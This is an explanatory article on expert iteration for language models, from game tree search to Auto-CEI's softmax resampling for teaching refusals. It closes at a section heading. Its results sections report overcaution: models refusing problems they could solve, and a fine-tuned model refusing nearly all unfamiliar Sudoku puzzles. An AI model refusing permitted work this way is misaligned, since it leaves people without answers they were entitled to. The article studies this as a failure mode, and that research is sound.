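# Expert iteration by reward-weighted resampling: how language models are retrained on their own best answers

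## What is expert iteration, and how can sampling play the expert?

Expert iteration trains a model on better answers than it usually gives. A slow procedure, called the expert, uses the current model and extra computation to produce these answers. The model, called the apprentice, then trains to imitate them. The improved model makes the next expert stronger, and the loop repeats. The method comes from board games, where the expert was a search through possible moves. For language models, the expert is often much simpler. It samples several answers to a question, scores them, and favours the good ones. Softmax resampling does this last step by redrawing at random from the sampled answers, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be drawn.

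### Policies, rewards and two temperatures

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A random draw from these probabilities picks the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a given question is called a policy.

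A reward is a number that a checker or a learned model assigns to an answer. For a maths problem with a known result, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given example answers. It minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples, so an answer with probability 0.01 contributes a loss of 4.6 and one with probability 0.5 contributes 0.7. The loss has no reward term, so rewards affect training only through which answers enter the training set and how many times each appears.

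As the model writes each token, the sampler divides every logit by the sampling temperature, T, before applying the softmax. Three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2.

The reward temperature, τ, controls how strongly resampling favors finished answers with higher rewards. In *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes K answers, which receive rewards r_1 to r_K. The procedure then draws answer i from this set with probability exp(r_i/τ) divided by the sum of exp(r_j/τ) over all K answers. An answer with reward 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as one with reward 0 when τ = 0.5, and about 55 times as likely when τ = 0.25.

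T and τ are easy to confuse because both are called "temperature" and both appear in a softmax. T affects which answers are available to choose from, while τ affects how often each of those answers enters the training set. No setting of τ can add an answer that the sampler did not produce.

### A search tree as the expert

Imitation learning usually needs a good expert from the start, such as a record of human play. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, removed that requirement by letting the learner improve its own expert. They worked with Hex, a game in which two players place stones on hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board.

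Their expert was Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position it simulates many games, counts how often it has tried each move and how those games ended, and steers later simulations towards the moves that have done well. After 10,000 simulations it plays the move it has visited most. The apprentice was a neural network that assigns probabilities to moves directly, with no lookahead. In outline:

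```
apprentice = initial policy
expert     = tree search guided by apprentice
repeat:
    positions  = sample from games the apprentice plays against itself
    targets    = run the expert on each position, record its preferences
    apprentice = train a network to predict targets from positions
    expert     = tree search guided by the new apprentice
```

The last line distinguishes this from ordinary imitation. The search adds a bonus to each move in proportion to the apprentice network's probability for it, and the bonus shrinks as visits to the move accumulate. Simulations therefore start with the moves the network rates highly, but their results can later outweigh its ratings. Guided search won 97% of games against unguided search. Using the network made the search about half as fast, but doubling the simulations of the unguided search would have given it only a 56% win rate against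 the original.

How quickly the apprentice improves depends on the gap in strength between it and the expert, and on how much of that gap retraining closes. The gap limits how much the apprentice can gain in one round, but even a strong search helps little if the network cannot learn to reproduce its choices.

### What the apprentice should copy

The network can be trained to copy the move that the search finally chose. The loss for a position s is then −log π(a\*|s), where a\* is the most visited move, and all other moves count as equally wrong. Alternatively, the network can be trained to copy the whole distribution of visits. If the search spent 5,200 of its 10,000 simulations on one move, 4,700 on another and 100 on a third, the targets are 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01. The loss is −Σ (n(s,a)/n(s)) log π(a|s), where n counts visits. Slightly preferring the second move now adds little to the loss,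 as it should, since the search visited the first two moves almost equally often.

Anthony and colleagues trained one network on hard targets and another on soft targets, using 100,000 positions. The networks predicted the search's move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% for the hard target and 47.7% for the soft one. Yet the soft-target network was stronger by 50±13 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against the other. Both networks always played their most likely move, so the gain did not come from one playing less randomly. Their explanation is that soft targets let a network give up accuracy where moves have similar value and gain it where the choice matters. The result covers one game on one board size, and 50 points is a modest edge. This was the first choice between hard and soft targets in expert iteration, and it recurs with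 language models as a choice between training on the best answer alone and training on a weighted spread of answers.

Additional data made a bigger difference. The team added three more batches of 100,000 positions, taken from games that the apprentice itself played, so that the training set covered the situations the network's own habits lead to. This procedure, dataset aggregation, raised the network by 120 Elo. It then won 87 of 162 games against the search that had taught it, with no lookahead of its own. (The experiment does not separate the benefit of better-placed positions from the benefit of having four times as many.)

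When the expert improves from round to round, old data records the choices of a weaker expert, so it is less clear whether to keep it. The Hex experiments compared three approaches. A batch version discarded its dataset after each of three rounds and built a new one of 243,000 expert moves. One online version made 24,300 moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000, while another kept every move and enlarged the dataset by 10% each round. Both online versions clearly beat the batch version, and keeping every move was marginally better than keeping only recent ones. Reusing old moves probably helps because each round then needs fewer new ones, so the expert improves more often. Language-model training also involves deciding whether to keep answers from earlier rounds.

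All three versions also learned stronger play faster than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that raises or lowers the probability of moves according to how games turn out. Every run started from the same pretrained network.

In a longer run, the network was given a second output that estimated the chance of winning. The resulting player had no Hex knowledge beyond the rules. It beat MoHex 1.0, a heavily engineered program, in 75.3% of games when both used 10,000 search iterations, in 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000, and in 55.6% when MoHex took four seconds a move, more than six times as long as the new player. An early version of the paper misidentified the opponent as MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo stronger on a larger board, so the match shows that the new player was competitive but not whether it was the best. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, used the same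 loop to reach the top level in Go, with roughly 100,000 times the training computation.

### Replacing the tree with samples

Tree search is useful when it returns to the same positions many times, because its estimates are averages over repeated visits. This is possible in Hex but mostly not in text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that tree search failed as a way to train a reasoning model because the space of possible continuations is exponentially larger than in chess and the value model that has to guide each step was hard to train. Search could still help at answering time, but repeatedly improving the model through its own searches did not work well.

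Results from the game Hex give some idea of how much is lost when plain sampling replaces tree search. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo search, which also simulates games and averages the results but never adapts the policy that plays the simulations. Across six networks, with 800 simulations per move, Monte Carlo search added 96 to 354 Elo over the network playing without search, and tree search added 123 to 481. Depending on the network, Monte Carlo search gained 60% to 78% as much as tree search.

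That loss, which seems tolerable for one move, compounded over the training run because each round built on the weaker result of the previous one. The player trained with the plain-sampling expert lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 games to 108. A player whose expert adapted its simulations during the search, without storing a tree, beat it by 375 to 273. Both players were still improving when training stopped, so the final size of the difference is unknown.

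Zhao and colleagues use a simpler expert for language models. They have the model write K answers to each training question, score the answers, and resample them with probabilities given by a softmax over their rewards. The resampled answers replace the search's moves, and SFT replaces the network's imitation training. Nothing guides the model as it writes each answer, so all of the expert's advantage comes from the scoring afterwards. The method therefore suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

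If three of ten answers are correct, and correct answers get reward 1 and wrong ones 0, a redraw at τ = 0.5 produces a correct answer about 76% of the time, compared with 30% for the model. If all ten are correct, or all ten wrong, every weight is equal and the expert is no better than the apprentice. The gap between expert and apprentice that drives learning in Hex therefore exists only on questions where the model gets some answers right and others wrong.

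*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration to a language model, using proof search as the expert. STaR, RAFT and RFT, from 2022 and 2023, were early versions based on sampling and selecting answers.

### What the sampling expert cannot do

The main drawback of using sampling instead of search is that it can miss good answers the model considers unlikely. The Hex search tries every legal move in the current position at least once, so it can discover that a move the apprentice rated near zero is the best one. A sampler has only the answers the model happens to write. A softmax gives every possible text some probability above zero, but that probability may be too small to matter in practice. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Invisible Leash*, if one attempt succeeds with probability s, then n independent attempts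 contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. For s = 0.001, that is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 63% with a thousand. If s is one in a billion, no practical number of samples is enough, and when no sample is correct, there is no correct answer for the resampling to favour.

Wu and colleagues studied this in models trained by reinforcement learning, which also depends on the model's own samples. On hard graph-colouring problems, training raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model could already solve all of them given 2,048 attempts. Over 3,404 varied questions, the trained model ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 that its starting model never solved within the sampling budget, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. These runs did not use expert iteration, so they are evidence about it only by analogy. Still, the 48 newly solved questions suggest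 that imitating rare successes can change a model enough for it to reach new ones, which is the reason to run more than one round.

A sampling expert is also less certain than tree search to improve on its apprentice. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent system that borrows the structure of expert iteration but updates a stored memory instead of the model's weights. According to the report, tree search comes with a proof that it plays better than the policy guiding it. AutoFyn has no such guarantee, because its verifier may pass bad candidates and turn away good ones. This contrast is probably a little too neat, since AlphaGo Zero's developers still tested each new expert against the old one before adopting it. But the rules of Hex settle who won, and few checkers of written answers are that reliable.

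Another weakness of independent samples, shared by the plain Monte Carlo player, is that the sixteenth attempt doesn't benefit from the fifteen before it. Some current systems partly fix this by letting the model revise its earlier attempts. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a theorem prover revises its last failed proof until it finds a correct one or exhausts its budget, and its successful repairs become training data.

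### Expert iteration in 2026

Tree search remains in use where software can check each step. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a prover for the mathematics of optimization in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line of a proof. They ran two rounds of expert iteration, with search over proof steps as the expert. The share of test problems solved rose from 13.25% to 28.75% at the smallest search budget, and from 32% to 50% at 32 times that budget. The first round brought the larger gain. Fine-tuning the same starting model directly on formalised textbook proofs made it worse, which suggests that the model learns more easily from proofs in its own style than from correct proofs in another style.

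Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, used repeated repair as the expert instead of tree search. Their models turn a programming problem stated in ordinary language into a formal specification in Lean, or into a program that solves it. For each problem and task, the model writes one attempt at T = 0.7, then repairs it using compiler errors, failed tests and comments from other language models acting as judges. Repair lasts up to 8 rounds, or 16 in the last round of expert iteration. Only attempts that pass every check join the training set, and the method does not use a softmax over rewards.

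In the first round of expert iteration, 2,268 of 5,239 repair chains ended in an accepted answer. Only 685 of those were right at the first attempt, and the rest needed repairs. However, a chain uses several times the computation of a single sample, so a later test compared repair with independent sampling at the same number of model calls. On 75 contest problems, the final model produced an acceptable specification for 82.7% with up to 16 calls of successive repair, and for 61.3% with 16 independent samples. That model had been trained specifically on repair, so the margin may be smaller for models without that training.

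Each round retrained the 27-billion-parameter model from its original weights on all the data gathered so far. The share of problems for which at least one of four sampled specifications passed rose from 30.7% before expert iteration to 39.3% after one round and 47.3% after three. For programs, the share rose from 38.0% to 52.0%, then fell to 48.7%. The last stage also added a new source of problems, so neither the later gain nor the drop can be attributed to expert iteration alone. Reinforcement learning then raised the share for specifications from 40.7% to 84.3%, measured at the final evaluation's lower sampling temperature of T = 0.3.

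## How does one round of softmax resampling work, and what has it achieved?

Zhao and colleagues use softmax resampling as part of a larger method, Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration (Auto-CEI), which trains a language model to reason through problems and to say "I don't know" when a problem is beyond its ability. A model that always answers will be confidently wrong on hard problems, which is known as hallucination. But teaching it to refuse often makes it refuse problems it could have solved, which Zhao and colleagues call laziness. Auto-CEI tries to limit both failures by rewarding refusals according to how much reasoning came before them.

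### A starting model that sometimes refuses

Resampling can favour refusals only if the model already writes some, and most models rarely do. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave five models arithmetic puzzles of increasing difficulty. Without special instructions, the models almost never refused, even at levels where most of their answers were wrong.

Auto-CEI begins with an earlier method called R-Tuning. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first trains on worked solutions and then answers the training questions. R-Tuning leaves the correct answers unchanged and adds an apology to each wrong one, saying that the answer may contain mistakes. After a second round of fine-tuning on both kinds of answer, the model sometimes adds the apology unprompted. If fewer than 25% of its answers on a validation set are refusals, the process repeats.

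A refusal here is a complete attempt, including a final answer, followed by a disclaimer. This is milder than a bare "I don't know", but it makes refusals easy to check because readers can compare the disclaimed answer with the right one.

### Scoring the answers

Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers without a disclaimer get −1. The reward for a refusal depends on n, its number of reasoning steps:

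R = (1 − exp(−c₂(n − c₁))) / (1 + exp(−c₂(n − c₁)))

This is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. It crosses zero at the threshold c₁, so refusals longer than c₁ get a positive reward and shorter ones get a negative reward. The threshold starts at the mean number of steps in the starting model's answers. The constant c₂ sets the steepness. It is about 1.47 divided by the standard deviation, so that a refusal two standard deviations longer than the threshold gets a reward of 0.9.

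If the mean is 10 steps and the standard deviation is 4, a refusal after 7 steps earns about −0.5, one after 13 steps about 0.5, and one after 18 steps 0.9. Zhao and colleagues describe the positive rewards as a small compensation, but a very late refusal earns nearly as much as a correct answer.

The step count is crude. Zhao and colleagues explain in their appendix that the program counts the word "Since" in one task and full stops followed by a line break in the other two.

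### From sixteen answers to a training set

One round looks like this:

```
for each training question:
    sample 16 answers from the current model (T = 1.0, top-p = 0.95)
    score each answer
    redraw 16 answers with softmax weights (reward temperature τ)
    join the redrawn answers to the original 16
    delete every answer with reward −1
fine-tune the base model on all that remains
```

The top-p setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. Each round fine-tunes the original base model for two passes over the data, so improvements pass from one round to the next only through the data. Precision and refusal rates settled after about three rounds.

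The published pseudocode trains only on the redrawn answers. The joining and deletion steps appear only in the accompanying text, which is also unclear about how many answers to redraw, so 16 is an assumption.

The reward temperature τ is set to the accuracy of the first fine-tuned model, before R-Tuning, but never below 0.4 or above 0.7. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, that model scored 38.65%, so τ is 0.40. It scored 51.99% on the planning task Blocksworld, which gives 0.52, and 60.23% on the logic task BoardgameQA, which gives 0.60. The rule is meant to make a weak model concentrate on its best answers while allowing a strong one more variety.

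### A worked example

For example, the model might write 5 correct answers to a question, 4 long refusals with reward 0.5, 2 short refusals with reward −0.5, and 5 wrong answers. The table shows what happens to them in one round at the lowest and highest permitted values of τ.

| | Correct | Long refusal | Short refusal | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Original answers | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
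| Weight of each answer, τ = 0.4 | 12.18 | 3.49 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Share of redraws, τ = 0.4 | 80.3% | 18.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Average number in training set, τ = 0.4 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Weight of each answer, τ = 0.7 | 4.17 | 2.04 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Share of redraws, τ = 0.7 | 66.8% | 26.2% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Average number in training set, τ = 0.7 | 15.7 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0 |

Each answer is weighted by exp(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.4, the five correct answers have a combined weight of 60.9 out of 75.9, so each redraw has about an 80% chance of picking a correct answer. Sixteen redraws therefore yield 12.8 correct answers on average, and combining them with the original answers adds the original five correct ones.

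Correct answers make up about 66% of the training set at τ = 0.4 and 59% at τ = 0.7. If the procedure deleted wrong answers but did no redrawing, correct answers would make up 5 of 11, or 45%.

In the original sample, the model attempted an answer without a disclaimer 10 times out of 16, or 62.5% of the time. Deletion removes half of those attempts and leaves every refusal in place, so a model trained to imitate what remains would refuse this question more often. Redrawing copies the correct answers, which slightly more than offsets the deletion at τ = 0.4 and falls slightly short at τ = 0.7. The reward temperature can therefore determine whether training makes the model more or less likely to attempt an answer to a question like this one.

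Joining weakens the effect of the softmax. Without joining, correct answers would make up about 81% of the remaining data at τ = 0.4 and 70% at τ = 0.7. Zhao and colleagues include the step because resampling discards some of the answers the model explored. In the example, at τ = 0.4, a given long refusal has a 47% chance of never being drawn in 16 redraws, and a given correct answer has a 6% chance. Joining guarantees that each appears at least once, which is a simple form of data reuse.

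The redraw also gives more weight to hard questions. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, just deleting the wrong answers leaves a single example. Redrawing at τ = 0.4 puts about 15 or 16 copies of that answer in the training set, although the model then sees the same text many times.

### Why deletion is necessary

If all 16 answers are wrong, the softmax weights them equally, and joining would put 32 wrong answers into the training set. Fine-tuning on them would make the model more likely to give wrong answers. Deleting them means the model learns nothing from that question, which is better than learning mistakes.

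However, deletion never removes a refusal, because a refusal's reward is always above −1. Suppose the model gives 15 wrong answers and one short refusal with reward −0.5. After redrawing at τ = 0.4, joining and deletion, the training set for that question contains only about four copies of the short refusal. The penalty for giving up early makes short refusals less common than better answers to the same question, but it can't help when there are none.

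### Moving the refusal threshold

The "curriculum" in Auto-CEI is a gradual change in c₁, the number of steps at which refusing starts to earn a positive reward. Raising it makes the model reason for longer before a refusal pays. To choose the threshold, Zhao and colleagues maximise

f = (1 − λ) × precision + λ × (1 − refusal rate)

Precision is the share of correct answers among those without a disclaimer. With λ = 0.2, precision counts four times as much as willingness to answer.

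Auto-CEI searches for the best threshold by hill climbing. It runs expert iteration until the results settle, measures f on the validation set, and moves the threshold slightly up or down. It keeps a move that raises f and stops when neither neighbouring threshold gives a higher f. This finds the best threshold only if f has a single peak, which Zhao and colleagues assume.

Each move shifts the threshold by at most half a reasoning step, and the threshold must stay within two standard deviations of the starting mean. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 4, one move changes a refusal's reward by no more than about 0.09. Every move requires its own expert iteration run, so five thresholds at three rounds each would take 15 rounds of sampling and fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues list the long running time as one of the method's limitations.

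λ determines only where the search stops and does not affect training at a given threshold, so a user who wants a bolder or more cautious model can reuse the models already trained.

### Results on three reasoning tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. BoardgameQA gives facts and rules, some of them contradictory, and asks whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown. "Unknown" is an answer about the facts here, not a refusal. MATH consists of competition math problems, and Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.

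There were five comparison methods:

- SFT on the supplied solutions.
- Plain expert iteration, which keeps only correct answers and never teaches refusal.
- R-Tuning after SFT, which is also Auto-CEI's starting point.
- R-Tuning after plain expert iteration.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

Each cell gives accuracy, precision and refusal rate in percent, followed by f at λ = 0.2 where the paper reports it. Refusals count as failures in the accuracy figure.

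| Method | BoardgameQA | MATH | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 / 60.2 / – | 38.7 / 38.7 / – | 52.0 / 52.0 / – |
| Plain expert iteration | 67.8 / 67.8 / – | 42.0 / 42.0 / – | 71.0 / 71.0 / – |
| SFT + R-Tuning | 55.2 / 80.4 / 31.3; 0.780 | 19.5 / 60.7 / 67.9; 0.550 | 38.5 / 90.7 / 57.5; 0.811 |
| Expert iteration + R-Tuning | 57.8 / 80.8 / 28.5; 0.789 | 29.6 / 55.8 / 47.0; 0.552 | 67.9 / 94.0 / 27.7; 0.896 |
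| DPO | 49.3 / 54.2 / 9.0; 0.615 | 40.0 / 42.2 / 5.1; 0.527 | 35.2 / 38.1 / 8.2; 0.486 |
| Auto-CEI | 59.7 / 84.5 / 29.4; 0.817 | 35.6 / 55.6 / 36.1; 0.575 | 74.8 / 91.5 / 18.3; 0.896 |

Auto-CEI solves fewer problems than plain expert iteration on BoardgameQA and MATH, but it also gives far fewer wrong answers. Per 100 questions, it gets 8 fewer right and 21 fewer wrong on BoardgameQA, and 6 or 7 fewer right and 30 fewer wrong on MATH. That is a good tradeoff wherever a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

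On Blocksworld, Auto-CEI has the highest accuracy, despite refusing 18% of the problems. Its lead over plain expert iteration may be partly due to chance, which could shift each figure by about two points on a test set of 500 problems. The table has no error bars.

The fairest baseline for Auto-CEI is probably R-Tuning after expert iteration, which also trains the model both to solve problems and to refuse, but has no softmax, length reward or curriculum. Auto-CEI beats it by 0.028 on BoardgameQA and 0.023 on MATH, and ties with it on Blocksworld. Auto-CEI looks a little better if the score is instead correct answers minus wrong ones, leading every other method by about 5 points on BoardgameQA, 4 on Blocksworld and a negligible 0.3 on MATH.

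The ranking also depends on λ. Zhao and colleagues report a second set of results for λ = 0.5, which weights precision and willingness to answer equally. At this setting Auto-CEI refuses less often, 24.6% of the time on MATH and 5.9% on Blocksworld. But plain expert iteration, which never refuses, scores higher by the same formula on MATH (0.71 against 0.63) and BoardgameQA (0.84 against 0.77). Auto-CEI stays ahead only on Blocksworld, so the argument for it depends on users caring much more about errors than about refusals.

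The DPO result is weak evidence about DPO in general, because the training seems to have failed. On Blocksworld, the trained model ranked only 30% of answer pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers, which makes good and bad ones hard to tell apart with limited data.

Two further measurements support the claim that Auto-CEI refuses roughly when it should. As answers get longer, the error rate rises steeply with SFT and plain expert iteration but stays fairly level with Auto-CEI, which refuses more often instead. The answers Auto-CEI disclaims are also mostly wrong. On BoardgameQA, 12% of them are correct, compared with 20% for SFT followed by R-Tuning, and on MATH 10% compared with 14%. The result is weaker on Blocksworld, where 27% of refusals accompany a correct plan, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge needless refusals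 as an unsolved problem.

Auto-CEI gave a stronger result on BoardgameQA with a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v3. The model refused 19.8% of questions and answered 93.5% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 75.5% from plain expert iteration, a drop of half a point where Llama's was 8 points on the same task. Its value of f was 0.908, against 0.796 for expert iteration followed by R-Tuning. We can't tell from one run on one task why the two models differed.

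### Which parts of the method matter

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the curriculum by keeping the refusal threshold at its starting value. Without the curriculum, accuracy was lower on every task, by 3.6 points on BoardgameQA, 8.4 on MATH and 6.4 on Blocksworld, and refusals were more common. But precision was slightly higher on BoardgameQA and Blocksworld.

The curriculum's benefit looks more modest when those figures are put into the formula for f. Without the curriculum, f is 0.816 on BoardgameQA and 0.894 on Blocksworld, each within about 0.002 of the full method. On these tasks the curriculum mostly trades some precision for more answers. On MATH, it raises f from 0.52 to 0.57. Without it, the fixed threshold left the MATH model below its R-Tuning starting point of 0.55, because expert iteration had made the model answer more often but be right less often when it did.

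No experiment isolates the effect of the resampling. None in the main text or appendices varies τ, drops the joining step, or replaces the softmax with deletion alone. The plain expert iteration baseline does not isolate it either, because that baseline also removes every refusal. The results therefore support the method as a whole, and a simpler rule for choosing answers might have done as well. Testing this would take little extra work, since the same 16 scored answers per question could be used in the first round of each version.

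The paper also found little room for improvement on easier problems. R-Tuning already works well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The paper attributes this to the short solutions, which leave fewer chances for errors to build up.

### Reasoning length as a measure of difficulty

Auto-CEI assumes that harder problems need more reasoning steps. A refusal after a long attempt therefore suggests that the problem is beyond the model's ability, while a refusal after a short one suggests that the model stopped too soon. Zhao and colleagues checked the assumption on MATH, where people have labelled each problem's difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Average length rises with the level, but the reported correlation is only 0.349. That accounts for about 12% of the variation, so length is a poor guide to the difficulty of any single problem.

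Length may also not track difficulty on unfamiliar problems. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the two are somewhat correlated on problems close to the training data, but not on problems with a different structure. Auto-CEI's tests use the same benchmarks as its training, where the assumption that length tracks difficulty is most likely to hold.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily turn a failing attempt into a correct one, either. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model solved them and compared its longer and shorter answers to each. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at every length. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer and was lower for shorter and longer answers. This suggests that discouraging early refusals helps mainly on questions the model can sometimes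 solve. On the hardest questions, the length reward may only teach the model to write more before it gives up.

Some later work does the reverse and rewards models for stopping their reasoning sooner. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, studied questions that lack information needed to answer them. Reasoning models tended to write more on these than on answerable questions, though they noticed the gap within the first quarter or so of their reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward that falls the longer the model reasons past that point. Across four models, the share of unanswerable questions correctly declined rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and reasoning became 44% shorter.

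The two results are compatible because the questions differ. A missing number can be obvious after one reading, but a model may have to work for a while before it can detect that a proof or plan is too hard. A single length threshold therefore can't suit both cases, and an assistant in ordinary use will encounter both.

### Other ways to reward a refusal

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, attempting a question with pass rate p earns 2p − 1 on average, so refusing is better whenever it earns more than that. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a fixed refusal reward of 0 therefore sets a threshold of 50%, meaning the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adjusts the threshold by changing the penalty for errors. With a penalty of λ (not the same λ as in Auto-CEI), the model should refuse when its chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ).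 The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

By the same arithmetic, Auto-CEI's threshold for refusing changes with the length of the reasoning. A refusal worth −0.5 is better than an answer only if the pass rate is below 25%. The cutoff rises to 75% for a refusal worth 0.5 and 95% for one worth 0.9. This would make sense if long reasoning were a reliable sign that the model was likely to answer wrongly.

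Auto-CEI's softmax resampling, however, favours attempts more than this arithmetic suggests. In the 16-answer example, half of the undisclaimed attempts were correct, so an attempt earned an average reward of 0, while a long refusal earned 0.5. A method that maximised average reward would move towards long refusals. Resampling at τ = 0.4 instead produced a training set with slightly more attempts than before, because it deletes the wrong ones and copies the right ones.

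TIAR also uses a more direct measure of difficulty than length. It estimates the pass rate from the answers the model has just written and sets the refusal reward to 1 minus twice that rate, so refusing earns 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Auto-CEI already draws and scores 16 answers per question, so it could make the same estimate without generating or scoring any more. Length has the advantage of separating a lazy refusal from a well-considered one on the same question. The two measures could be combined.

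### Does the training carry over to new tasks?

The most worrying evidence about methods like Auto-CEI comes from a test on unfamiliar problems. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One version used rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on the model's own correct solutions and valid refusals. It did well on new Countdown puzzles, solving 59% and refusing 35%. On Sudoku, which was not in the training data, it refused 95% of the puzzles and solved none, while the original model had solved 47%. A 14-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way.

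The paper's own reinforcement learning method solved 61% of the Countdown puzzles and refused 37%. On Sudoku, it still solved 46% and refused 37%. The RFT model seems to have learned to refuse any problem that looked long or unfamiliar, rather than only those it couldn't solve.

This does not test Auto-CEI directly, because the RFT version trained on a fixed dataset, with no repeated rounds, softmax weights or penalty for refusing early. Still, Auto-CEI also teaches refusal by imitation, and Zhao and colleagues do not report what happens when a model trained on one task is tested on another. Running the Blocksworld model on MATH would be one way to check.

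The same experiments support starting Auto-CEI from a model that already refuses. When Guan and colleagues only gave refusals a reward of 0 or 0.5 during reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model refused fewer than 1% of Countdown puzzles, because it wrote too few refusals to learn from. Their full method fixed this by rewriting each failed attempt as a refusal and adding it to the training batch, much as R-Tuning does. Even without this rewriting, the larger model learned to refuse 25% of the puzzles with a refusal reward of 0.

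Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, also found reinforcement learning ahead of fine-tuning, this time on factual questions and with the same Llama model that Auto-CEI used. Their rewards were 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. Averaged over four benchmarks, with no documents to consult, the models performed as follows:

| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
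| None | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| RFT with refusals | 31.7% | 56.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.0% | 20.5% |

Reinforcement learning cut errors by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point. RFT did not reduce errors, probably in large part because of how Wei and colleagues chose its training data. They drew 256 answers to each question and used a refusal as the target only if every answer was wrong, so a question that the model got right once in 256 attempts became an example of answering confidently. Auto-CEI draws only 16 answers, which would usually include no correct one for such a question, and it would keep any refusals among them. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against this way of choosing training data than against fine-tuning on sampled answers.

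Refusal training can also make a model more cautious without making it any better at judging its own answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents. Fine-tuning raised one 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted barely changed. Auto-CEI did better on Blocksworld, where it cut refusals from 57.5% at its R-Tuning starting point to 18.3% and kept precision at about 91%. Compared with expert iteration followed by R-Tuning, it mostly traded slightly lower precision for fewer refusals.

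The answering model itself may not need to learn to refuse. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate selector to predict whether each of its answers was correct. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers to trivia questions, and the system showed an answer only when its predicted chance of being right was high enough. A filter based on the original model's confidence let through answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% were wrong. Several versions of reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, though each used only 504 training questions.

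A selector like this could be added to plain expert iteration, which solved more problems than Auto-CEI on two of the three tasks. It would be trained on the 16 scored answers per question. But it would have the same difficulty with new material. On a second set of factual questions, the selector that Terven and colleagues trained beat the confidence filter but scored below a system that refused every question.

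## What distribution is the model being trained towards?

Softmax resampling works on a handful of answers at a time, but it also sets a target for the whole model. If the model wrote an unlimited number of answers to a question x, the redrawn answers would follow the tilted distribution:

π\*(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the current model's probability for answer y, and r(x,y) is the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of π(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

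Suppose the model solves a question 20% of the time, correct answers have a reward of 1, wrong ones have a reward of 0, and τ = 0.5. The tilt multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e² ≈ 7.39 and leaves the wrong ones unchanged. The values now sum to 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 = 2.28. Correct answers make up 1.48 of that, so their probability after normalizing is 65%.

### The trade-off behind the tilt

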